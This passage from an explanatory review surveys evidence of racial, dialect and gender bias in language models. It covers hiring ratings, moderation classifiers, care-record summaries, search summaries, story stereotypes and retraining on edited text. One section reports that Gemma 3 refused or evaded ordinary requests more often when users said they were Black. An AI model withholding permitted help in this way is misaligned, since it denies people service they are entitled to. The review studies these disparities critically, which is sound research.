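Only 116 of the 2,964 tests (19 models, 39 questions and four groups) gave a statistically significant result after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg therefore also counts how many models show a gap in the same direction. Eighteen of the 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive, although the average gap was 0.012 and only one model's gap was significant. If the direction of each model's gap were an independent coin toss, 18 or more would go that way about four times in 100,000. But the models aren't independent. They learned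 from overlapping text and judged the same names, so a quirk in the name list could shift all their ratings in the same direction. For example, the list puts "Rajesh", a common Indian name, among the Arab names, and its Black women's names include "Bessie", "Hattie" and "Mable", which may suggest age.

The introductions also gave the models very little information. In one example, the person enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. A name may matter more in an introduction like this than in a full résumé.

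For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in both standard and African American English. The table compares the resulting gaps with those for Black names, in "yes" answers per hundred.

| Judgement | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
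| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models rated the dialect texts as less professional, less educated and less hireable. Of the 304 dialect tests, 121 (40%) were significant, compared with 4% of the name tests. Llama 4 Maverick had the most extreme results. It rated 94% of the standard texts as professional in tone, but none of the dialect texts. It also predicted prison for 22% of the writers of the dialect texts and none of the writers of the standard texts.

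### How a name and a dialect can have opposite effects

A name and a dialect can both suggest that someone is Black, yet the name raised hireability and the dialect lowered it. Törnberg attributes this difference to developers training models against the bias that is easiest to find. An auditor can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in a résumé and compare the scores, so companies have good reason to correct any gap, and they may have overcorrected. Dialect is harder to swap, and fewer people think to test it.

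This fits the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, in which training improved the model's statements about a named group but changed its response to dialect little. It also resembles the gap between GPT-4's fair answers to direct questions and its biased scores on the Word Association Test. But Törnberg tested only finished models and did not compare versions from before and after post-training, so overcorrection remains a plausible guess.

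Another possible explanation is that a model responds to the words that usually appear around each cue, without first translating both cues into "Black". Names appear in news reports, biographies and staff lists, while dialect spellings mostly appear in casual writing. Hofmann and colleagues point out that web text also contains mock versions of the dialect, written to ridicule its speakers. Filters remove much genuine dialect text from pretraining data, so the mockery may have a disproportionate influence. A model that learned from these contexts would link the dialect with informality and insult even if it had no negative associations with the names.

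The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause is narrow post-training, developers could add dialect pairs to it. If the model has learned separate associations from separate contexts, correcting its response to one cue may not change its response to another, such as a regional accent in a transcript.

### Side-by-side comparisons

Employers usually rank applicants against each other. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The models saw the two versions in each pair either separately or together in one prompt.

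The researchers measured each gap with Cohen's $d$, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. An average difference of half a point with a standard deviation of one point gives 0.5, which counts as a medium effect. When the models rated one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard version as more articulate, with $d$ between about 0.59 and 0.69. When they saw both versions together, most gaps grew. In DeepSeek-V3, $d$ rose by 52% on average and exceeded 0.5 for every trait except determination.

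Cohen's $d$ can rise without any change in the average gap if the ratings become more consistent. The researchers therefore also measured the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction, and this rose too. But two other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the increase, so it may depend on the model.

The likely reason is that a model reading one tweet can base most of its rating on what the tweet says, but two tweets with the same meaning differ only in dialect. Such comparisons represent hiring poorly, because no two applicants submit the same text in different dialects, and real differences in content would also affect the ratings. The same effect may have enlarged the gaps in Törnberg's results, since his models judged dialect texts in batches of ten that mixed both dialects, rather than one at a time.

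Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side prompts, this enlarged the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that models respond more favorably when the cue is explicit, although the paper presents the two as contrary. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without quoting any dialect, whereas the later study both named and quoted the dialect. A model can avoid insulting African Americans as a group and still treat the label "African American Vernacular English" as a sign of bad writing.

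### Stating an identity and signalling it

A user's identity may also affect the help they get. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user wrote "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same sentence with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". In others, the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

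One of the models, Qwen, never refused. The other, Gemma 3, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users said they were Black than when they said they were White. When dialect was the only cue, its refusal rate differed by 0.6 points between African American and standard English. Answers to African American English were slightly more negative than answers to standard English, by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But answers to users who said they were Black were slightly less negative than answers to users who said they were White.

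Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past safety rules that a stated identity triggers. Their counts suggest instead that leaving out the personal introduction reduced evasions. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright blocks, and users who said they were White received the most. Nearly all the rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. There were 630 evasions for users who said they were Black, 116 for those who wrote in African American English and 95 for those who wrote in standard English without stating an identity. Writing in African American English therefore didn't reduce evasions compared with standard English.

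The penalty for saying "Black" instead of "White" still holds, because those two prompts differ by only one word. This gap in quality of service is in the opposite direction from Törnberg's hireability result, where Black names helped. How a model treats someone who asks it for help may not reliably predict how it rates the same person as an applicant.

### The wording of patients' messages

Phrasing can affect a model's answers even when it carries no obvious information about a group. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed nonclinical features of patients' messages and compared the treatment that models recommended. The recommendations depended partly on these features, and the effects differed between gender groups. In MIT News, Gourabathina warned that developers often train and test such models on medical exam questions, then use them for quite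 different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

Wording can produce a disparity in two ways. First, one group may more often use wording that lowers the chance of a recommendation. In an invented example, a model recommends an appointment for 60% of patients who write plainly and 50% of those who write hesitantly, whatever their gender. If 30% of women and 10% of men write hesitantly, the model recommends appointments for 57% of women and 59% of men. Second, hesitant wording may lower the chance more for women than for men, which would produce a disparity even if both wrote hesitantly equally often.

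A matched pair that changes only the patient's gender would detect a model that answers the same message differently for men and women. But even if the model gives both the same answer, women as a group could get fewer appointments if they tend to word their messages differently, and the test would miss this. The same could happen with clinical notes. Doctors write words of doubt more often about Black patients, so a model that responded to those words identically for everyone could still recommend less care for Black patients.

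Researchers therefore need to change the wording as well as the group, and to measure how often each group's texts contain that wording. Hofmann and colleagues did something like this when they repeated their tests on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which differed in topic as well as grammar, and the results were similar overall. Unpaired texts are closer to what a deployed model would process, but they lose the main advantage of matched pairs because a difference in ratings could come from the topic.

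### When "unprofessional" is an accurate answer

The largest gap Törnberg found, for professional tone, is also the easiest to defend. If most American recruiters reserve the word "professional" for standard English, a model's "no" for a dialect text matches how they use it. Törnberg replies that African American English is fully rule-governed, so there is no linguistic basis for the penalty. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because professional tone is a social judgement. Without people's ratings of the same texts, it is also unclear whether the models penalise dialect more than people do or to the same degree.

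Conventions about office language don't explain the answers to the other questions as well. Sixteen of the 19 models rated dialect writers as less intelligent, with an average gap of 0.179. Those conventions don't make that rating correct, or explain why a model would expect the writer to go to prison. These smaller gaps are better evidence of prejudice than the gap of 0.774.

A model can describe a norm accurately and still lead to an unfair decision. An employer hiring for a warehouse may not need formal prose, and a model that lets tone affect its overall score would reject dialect speakers for something unrelated to the job. Pension tables based on true averages raised a similar problem in the *Manhart* case.

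### How natural the dialect texts are

Rewriting a text by rule can produce sentences nobody would say. Törnberg applied nine grammatical features wherever they fitted, and Haq and Saldías used a single instruction for each dialect. As printed, their African American English prompt contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which isn't grammatical in any dialect. A model may treat such a text as a caricature or a string of errors.

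The tweets are less open to this criticism, because the dialect versions are the originals and the standard versions are the translations. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply reacting to dialects or mistakes in general, but texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern. Each of eight features of African American English, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", evoked the stereotypes when tested separately.

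Texts with more dialect features produced stronger stereotypes. The paired tweets came from a collection that kept only tweets with 99.9% confidence of being in the dialect, so the effect should be smaller than the averages suggest for a long message with one "ain't". Many speakers also switch to standard English in a cover letter, so the dialect is more likely to reach a model through social media posts, chat interviews or messages to a clinic.

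### When small gaps change decisions

A gap of 0.03 may have no effect when applicants' qualifications differ widely, but it matters more when they are similar. If two applicants would otherwise tie, even a tiny, consistent preference decides who gets the job.

Small gaps can also build up over several stages. Suppose an employer uses a model for three rounds of screening, and each round passes 50% of one group and 47% of another. After three rounds, 12.5% of the first group remain and 10.4% of the second, so the second group's success rate is 17% lower. This assumes every round has the same bias, which is plausible if one model runs them all.

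An average can also hide decisions that change in both directions. If changing the names of 100 applicants turns ten rejections into acceptances and ten acceptances into rejections, the average gap is zero, even though the name changed the outcome for 20 people. Measuring the size of differences regardless of direction, as Kondapally and colleagues did, helps detect these changes.

On the question closest to hiring, most minority names did slightly better than White ones, so the name results are not strong evidence that employers' models reject minority applicants. A system that also scored self-discipline might cancel or reverse that advantage, depending on how it weighted the scores. The dialect gaps are large enough to affect many decisions without accumulating, if the model's input contains the dialect and the model's rating influences the decision.

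### Biases that models form by trial and error

A model can also treat groups unequally when it has no prior associations with them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game set in an invented city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a vacancy by choosing one of four applicants, one from each group, and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

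The jobs fell into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a model sorted groups into classes, the researchers used a stratification index, averaged over repeated games:

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} H(p_g)$$

Here $p_g$ is the distribution of group $g$'s hires across the four classes, and $H$ is the entropy in bits. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly and 2 if each group works in only one class. Choosing at random in each round scores about 0.25 rather than 0, because a small number of hires rarely divides evenly. People who played the same game scored 0.84. The newest models averaged 1.39, which is the score if each group has 85% of its jobs in one class and 15% in another. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

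The cause is too little experimenting. After a Tufa doctor succeeds, another Tufa is a sensible choice for the next medical job, since the model has no evidence that anyone else would do better. Repeating the choice doesn't reduce the expected number of successes, which is 36 however the 40 jobs are filled. But it also gives the model no evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had offered this explanation for stereotypes in people. Failure has a similar effect. People who saw one Tufa fail as a doctor were unlikely to hire another, according to *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), a news report on the published study.

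If the biases came from training text, the same group should end up in the same jobs every time. In most models, the assignments varied between games about as much as they did among people, which suggests that the early results in each game determined the assignments. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, it had one of the highest stratification scores (1.79) and the most consistent assignments, so particular names or their order in the prompt may have influenced its choices somewhat.

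Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than older and smaller ones, although they tend to do better on standard bias tests. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because better models draw firmer conclusions from past results. Asking models to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus for variety worked much better and brought nearly every model except Gemini below the random baseline. The bonus shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of job. But if groups really do differ in their success rates, for instance because of unequal schooling, the extra variety can mean fewer successful hires.

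Useful information about individuals also reduced the sorting. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape.

These biases form within a single conversation, from results the model can see. A model that scores each résumé in a new conversation can't develop them, but one that fills many jobs and keeps a record of how its hires turned out could, even if its developers had removed every stereotype from its training text.

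## Deployed systems: what has been observed in use

In a controlled experiment, a researcher chooses the texts, and the model's output doesn't affect anyone's job or the care they receive. When a company or public body deploys a model, the model processes real posts, records and searches, and people may act on its output.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Suppose a model screens résumés from 200 men and 100 women, and passes 60 of the men and 21 of the women to a recruiter. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is

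$$\frac{21/100}{60/200} = \frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.70$$

The four-fifths rule, which US agencies set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. This screen would fall below that threshold unless it passed at least 24 women.

The rule is rough, especially with few applicants. If a screen passes six of 20 men and two of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but passing one more woman would raise it to 1. Even in the larger pool, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in ten if men and women were equally likely to pass. The rule can also miss small gaps that build up over several rounds of screening, because each round may satisfy it on its own.

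A low ratio shows a disparity, which is the last of the four links from text to outcome. It doesn't show the cause. The women in the example may have had less experience, or the screen may have penalised something in their wording.

In American law, a disparate-impact claim challenges a practice because of its unequal effects, without requiring proof that anyone intended to discriminate. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that these claims remain available under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act because a June 2026 Justice Department opinion against the Uniform Guidelines lacks the force of law. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has said it will stop investigating them. The EEOC also voted on 8 December 2026 to drop the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind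 the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Several states, including New York, New Jersey, Illinois and California, allow disparate-impact claims under their own laws, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

### Toxicity scores for harmless posts

Websites use toxicity classifiers, programs that score how abusive a comment is, to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. To train one, people label thousands of comments as toxic or not, and the program learns to associate certain words with each label.

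Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a toxicity classifier in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. In its training comments, taken from Wikipedia's discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. This sixfold difference corresponds to a PMI of 2.6 bits between the word and the toxic label. The classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The study didn't track what happened to comments on a live site.

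In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with African American English. In widely used collections of labelled tweets, features of the dialect were correlated with labels for offensive language. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Some of the correlation came from the labellers, who were less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Here too, the disparity is in a classifier's errors on test data, so any effect on real users is an inference.

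In a later audit, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, as well as reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. They also missed hateful posts that used coded language, especially about LGBTQ people. When a classifier depends too heavily on single words, a group can therefore lose more of its own harmless posts and get less protection from attacks.

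This audit documents the association in systems that companies sell. The pairing is inferred, because the vendors keep their training data secret. The number of posts lost is also inferred, because each customer chooses the score at which the system blocks a post.

In the survey *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) found that all three groups reported more removals than other participants. Black participants' removed posts were often about racism, and transgender participants often had posts removed as "adult" content that they said followed the rules. Conservatives' removed posts included misinformation and offensive or allegedly offensive material. The survey relies on people's own reports, and it can't separate the effect of classifiers from that of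 human moderators' decisions or other users' complaints.

The four-fifths rule would be a poor test for moderation. If a platform removes 1% of one group's posts and 2% of another's, it keeps 99% and 98%. The ratio of those two rates is 0.99, which passes the rule even though the platform removes the second group's posts twice as often.

### Summaries of long-term care records

Social workers in Britain write long notes about the older people in their care, and some organisations now use language models to summarise them. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether a summary depends on the person's gender. He took real notes on 617 older people from a London local authority and used Llama 3 to make a version of each with the gender swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith with the same illnesses. He left out notes that wouldn't make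 sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma, a model of similar size from the same year, showed the most. These are some of its word counts:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
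| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The first row arises because Gemma more often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. The differences in the other rows are closer to judgements of need. Gemma described men as having a "complex medical history" and women with the same conditions as having a "medical history", and it more often described women as managing well "despite" their impairments. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "health complications".

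Gemma's summaries mentioned more illnesses for men mainly because the model left illnesses out for women, rather than inventing them for men. Rickman checked 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that wasn't in the notes.

Two older models from 2019 also described men and women differently, but in other ways. Meta's BART included a sentence about "unwise decisions" in one woman's summary but not in the man's. Google's T5 used "happy" 472 times for men and 346 times for women.

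The differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women are consistent, but most are small. Gemma used 4.7% more words about physical health for men and 8.1% more about mental health. The test behind these two figures overstates their certainty because it treats every word as a separate observation, although each record contributed six summaries per version. The differences for single words are better supported because they also had to pass a test that accounted for the record. Still, there were about 3,700 summaries for each gender, so "complex" can have appeared in at most 5% of the men's.

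Two programs for rating the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. This difference may favour men, because councils allocate care according to need and a bleaker summary may get someone more of it. A care manager who reads that a man is "unable" to look after himself may act sooner than one who reads that a woman "requires assistance". Judging the summaries by tone alone might therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which group is disadvantaged.

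That last step is an inference. Rickman documents different outputs for the same real notes, in a task that organisations already give to language models. He didn't trace the differences to word pairings in Gemma's training text or measure the care anyone received. He says an in-person visit should correct some first impressions from a summary, but doubts it would correct all of them. Gemma and Llama 3 both date from 2024, and we can infer little about newer models from the result, except that two similar models can produce completely different results.

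### Google's AI summaries and Algerians

In August 2026, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted an Instagram video of two Google searches. She first typed, in French, "I am alone with an Italian". The AI summary above the results advised her to enjoy the Italian charm, but to listen to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. She then changed "Italian" to "Algerian". Within its first two sentences, the new summary gave her police numbers to call or text if she felt in danger.

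The video went viral, and the French news site Next repeated and extended the experiment with Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, reports that all three favoured the Western nationalities tested and were less favourable to several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also presented "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous from the outset, which Saliou attributes to how common anti-Roma racism is.

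The two searches form a matched pair and document a biased output in a product that the public uses. One search for each nationality isn't enough to show how often this happens, and summaries may change from one day to the next. The results from the other chatbots make it less likely that the output was an isolated accident.

Word pairings in the training text could plausibly have led to the warning, but nobody has documented that link. Google's summaries draw on web search results, so the warning could instead have come from pages about Algerians that the search returned that day. In that case, retraining the model might not remove it. The summary portrays Algerian men to its readers as a threat, which is representational harm, but nobody has shown that an Algerian lost a job, a home or a friendship because of it.

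### StereoTales: 23 models in ten languages

The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026), connected the Google incident with a larger study from May. For that study, *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 recent models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so benefits commercially when tests find problems. They released their stories, ratings and code, so others can check the results.

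Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a religion or income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model made up everything else. Three other language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, gender, job and other attributes. To find associations, the researchers calculated what they call lift:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

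Suppose 10% of all characters work in finance, but 25% of characters that the prompt specified as Jewish do. The lift is the ratio of these rates, 2.5. Its base-2 logarithm is the PMI, calculated on the text models write instead of the text they were trained on. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which is a PMI of at least 1 bit.

That left 1,580 associations, many of them innocuous, such as older people being retired. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how harmful each one was as a stereotype, and about 15% of the associations that models produced counted as harmful. Every model produced some harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. More capable models did no better than weaker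 ones, although the newest models score almost perfectly on multiple-choice bias tests (Claude Opus scored 99.7% on one).

About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. French, Italian and Dutch shared many of their harmful associations, including one about immigration. A company that tested its model only in English could therefore miss harmful associations that users see in French.

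Le Jeune and colleagues also had the models rate the harm of their own associations. The models rated stereotypes about income, education, religion and immigration as less harmful than the panel did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. Companies that use one model to check another's output may therefore miss stereotypes in that output. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

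The panel was 90% White and entirely British, so it may have overlooked stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. A lift of 2 doesn't mean an association is false, since some associations match real differences between groups. The study documents associations in many current models, in a task that people do use them for, but it didn't measure any decision about a person. Le Jeune and colleagues think the overlap between models probably comes from shared training data and similar post-training, but they didn't examine either.

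### Why proof of harm is rarer than proof of bias

Biased output is easy to find, and anyone with access to a model can test for it. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, identified 16 studies that tested for gender bias, and 15 of them (93.7%) found it. That share may be inflated, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds bias than one that doesn't.

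To prove harm, a researcher needs to know what happened to real people, which group they belong to and whether the model changed the result. Usually only the employer, hospital or platform has the first two, and it has little reason to publish them. The people affected can't easily help, because they see only their own results. A woman who reads her care summary doesn't see what Gemma would have written about a man with the same illnesses, and a rejected applicant may not know that a model read the résumé. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, adds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

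The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026). The commissioner who voted against the change said it would make discrimination harder to prove. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the agency can still subpoena data for an investigation, and that some companies had used the figures to favour women and minorities. The reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could not show what a screening model did. Investigators mainly used them to decide which employers to look at first.

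Even with full records, small effects are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 47%, a researcher needs about 4,350 applicants from each group. Researchers can generate that many test cases in a laboratory in a day, but few employers fill enough similar jobs to get that many applicants. A larger sample also doesn't rule out other causes. If the groups differ in experience, or if a recruiter overrules the model more often for one of them, those differences will also affect the gap in outcomes.

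The small number of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare. Harm could still be rare, though, because a person or another source of information may correct a biased output before anyone acts on it.

A randomised trial could settle the question for one use. A council could give care managers either Gemma's summary or Llama 3's, chosen at random for each case, and compare the hours of care that men and women with similar needs receive. Since Llama 3's summaries didn't differ by gender, a wider gap between men and women under Gemma would be good evidence that the summaries affected their care. But the council would have to give some people a summary that it suspects is unfair. It could instead ask managers what they would have decided in old cases, which puts nobody's care at risk but measures only what managers say they would do.

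## Retraining experiments: removing, swapping and reweighting text

If a model uses "she" for nurses more often than "he", and its training text does too, the pairing in the text may have caused the model's behaviour, but so may other features that passages about nurses share. The best way to find out is to change the pairing in the text, train the model again and compare it with a model trained on the original text. If nothing else about the training differs, the change to the text must have caused any difference in behaviour beyond random variation. Few researchers can afford to repeat a full pretraining run, so most repeat only a short part of it, use small models, or change only the text for a later stage of training.

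### What a blocklist removes

The crudest change is to delete every document that contains a banned word. C4 was filtered this way, using a list originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without the list to see which documents it had removed.

The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, which is 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long page is more likely to contain at least one banned word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample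 of removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are rough, because they come from software that estimates a text's dialect after training on tweets and census data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 texts that the same software had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 23% to 45% of these texts, depending on the software's confidence score, and the share was lowest among texts with the highest scores. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Some of the documents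 counted in the 42% are therefore not in the dialect.

Many newer filters use trained classifiers instead of word lists, but they have a similar problem. Deas and colleagues compared 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also increased the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. Word lists remain relevant too, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four filters, including the C4 list.

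Filtering can also change what kind of dialect text remains. Before the C4 blocklist was applied, the most common feature of African American English in the corpus was leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running". Afterwards it was far less common. The annotators thought 51% of the remaining texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' suspicion that models learn about the dialect partly from imitations of it. The annotators also judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes, but agreed little on which ones.

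Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering text with blocklists and expect models trained on the filtered text to work poorly for minorities. This prediction is reasonable, but neither they nor Deas and colleagues tested it by training models with and without the deleted pages.

### Swapping pronouns in OLMo 2's training text

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did retrain models, using the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The Allen Institute publishes the training text in order, along with saved copies of the models from different points in training, so researchers can go back to an earlier point and continue with different text. Their experiment on gender had four steps:

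1. They tested the model on WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where the other version has "he". The model had to say which person the pronoun refers to. The researchers kept the pairs that it got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't.
2. They searched the stretch of training text just before that test for documents that mention the professions in those pairs.
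3. In those documents, they changed every pronoun that fitted the stereotype to the opposite gender. For mostly male professions, "he" became "she" and "his book" became "her book".
4. They returned to the saved model from before that stretch, trained it on the changed text and tested it again.

The researchers retrained the smaller model over a stretch of 500 training steps and the larger one over 150. Even with identical text and settings, two runs gave slightly different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across many processors. They therefore repeated the training on both the original and the changed text.

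Changing the pronouns reduced the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female professions. The smaller model was more biased to begin with and improved more. Swapping pronouns had also reduced bias in an earlier experiment on the Pythia models.

This is good evidence that pairings between pronouns and professions help cause the bias, since the edit changed little else. But the edit reverses the pairing instead of balancing it. In the toy corpus, it would put "he" in all 200 sentences about nurses. The edit also covered a very short part of training, and ordinary text later in pretraining might restore the association. WinoBias tests how a model reads a sentence, so a smaller gap there doesn't show that the model would treat job applicants more equally.

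A parallel experiment on facts suggests that direct pairings explain only part of what a model learns. The researchers picked facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of France, and replaced every document in the preceding stretch of training data that mentioned both terms, such as "Paris" and "France". This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the text, the model didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

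Direct pairings in the preceding stretch are therefore only part of the cause. The rest could come from links through shared neighbours, or from earlier stretches, where the researchers left documents containing both words unchanged. The more drastic deletion is harder to interpret, because replacing up to two-fifths of the text also changes its topics and word frequencies.

### Adding swapped copies

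Counterfactual data augmentation is a milder version of the pronoun swap. For each sentence that mentions a man or a woman, a program makes a copy with the gendered words swapped. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a two-sided version, which trains the model on both the originals and the copies, from a one-sided version, which uses only the copies.

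In the toy corpus, the two-sided version turns 180 nurse sentences with "she" and 20 with "he" into 200 of each. The one-sided version reverses the association in the new text, giving 20 with "she" and 180 with "he". Swapping each sentence with a probability of one half gives about 100 of each and keeps the corpus the same size.

Two-sided swapping also balances longer phrases, because it adds a gender-swapped copy of every sentence. The toy corpus has 4 sentences about female army nurses and 12 about male ones, and after swapping it has 16 of each. But a program that swaps only pronouns leaves first names unchanged, so 86% of the nurses would still have female names, and some sentences would refer to Mary as "he".

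Swapping words in real text often goes wrong. For *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), a person checked 100 decisions by a simple swapping program for each of three attributes. The program was right 40% of the time for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. Writers often use a pronoun where gender doesn't matter, so "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with "he". They usually mention someone's religion only when it is relevant, and swapping "Muslim" for "Buddhist" in a sentence about Ramadan makes it false.

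A more careful program, which used a language model to choose words and check the results, was right 77% of the time for gender, 78% for age and 46% for religion. But it found few sentences about age or religion that it could safely change. It reduced the imbalance between age groups in the text by only 6%, compared with 85% for the simple program.

Training on swapped sentences can also make a model worse at language. Parihar and colleagues trained several older models further on swapped news commentary. They also tried a version in which a larger model rewrote each swapped sentence with more context, and they dropped the 30% of rewrites for which the smaller model's predictions were most uncertain. The table shows how often each model rated a stereotype as more likely than its opposite on StereoSet, and how often it rated a meaningful word as more likely than an unrelated one.

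| Model and further training | Stereotype preferred | Meaningful word preferred |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 60.0% | 79.9% |
| BERT, swapped text | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| BERT, swapped and rewritten text | 57.8% | 78.7% |
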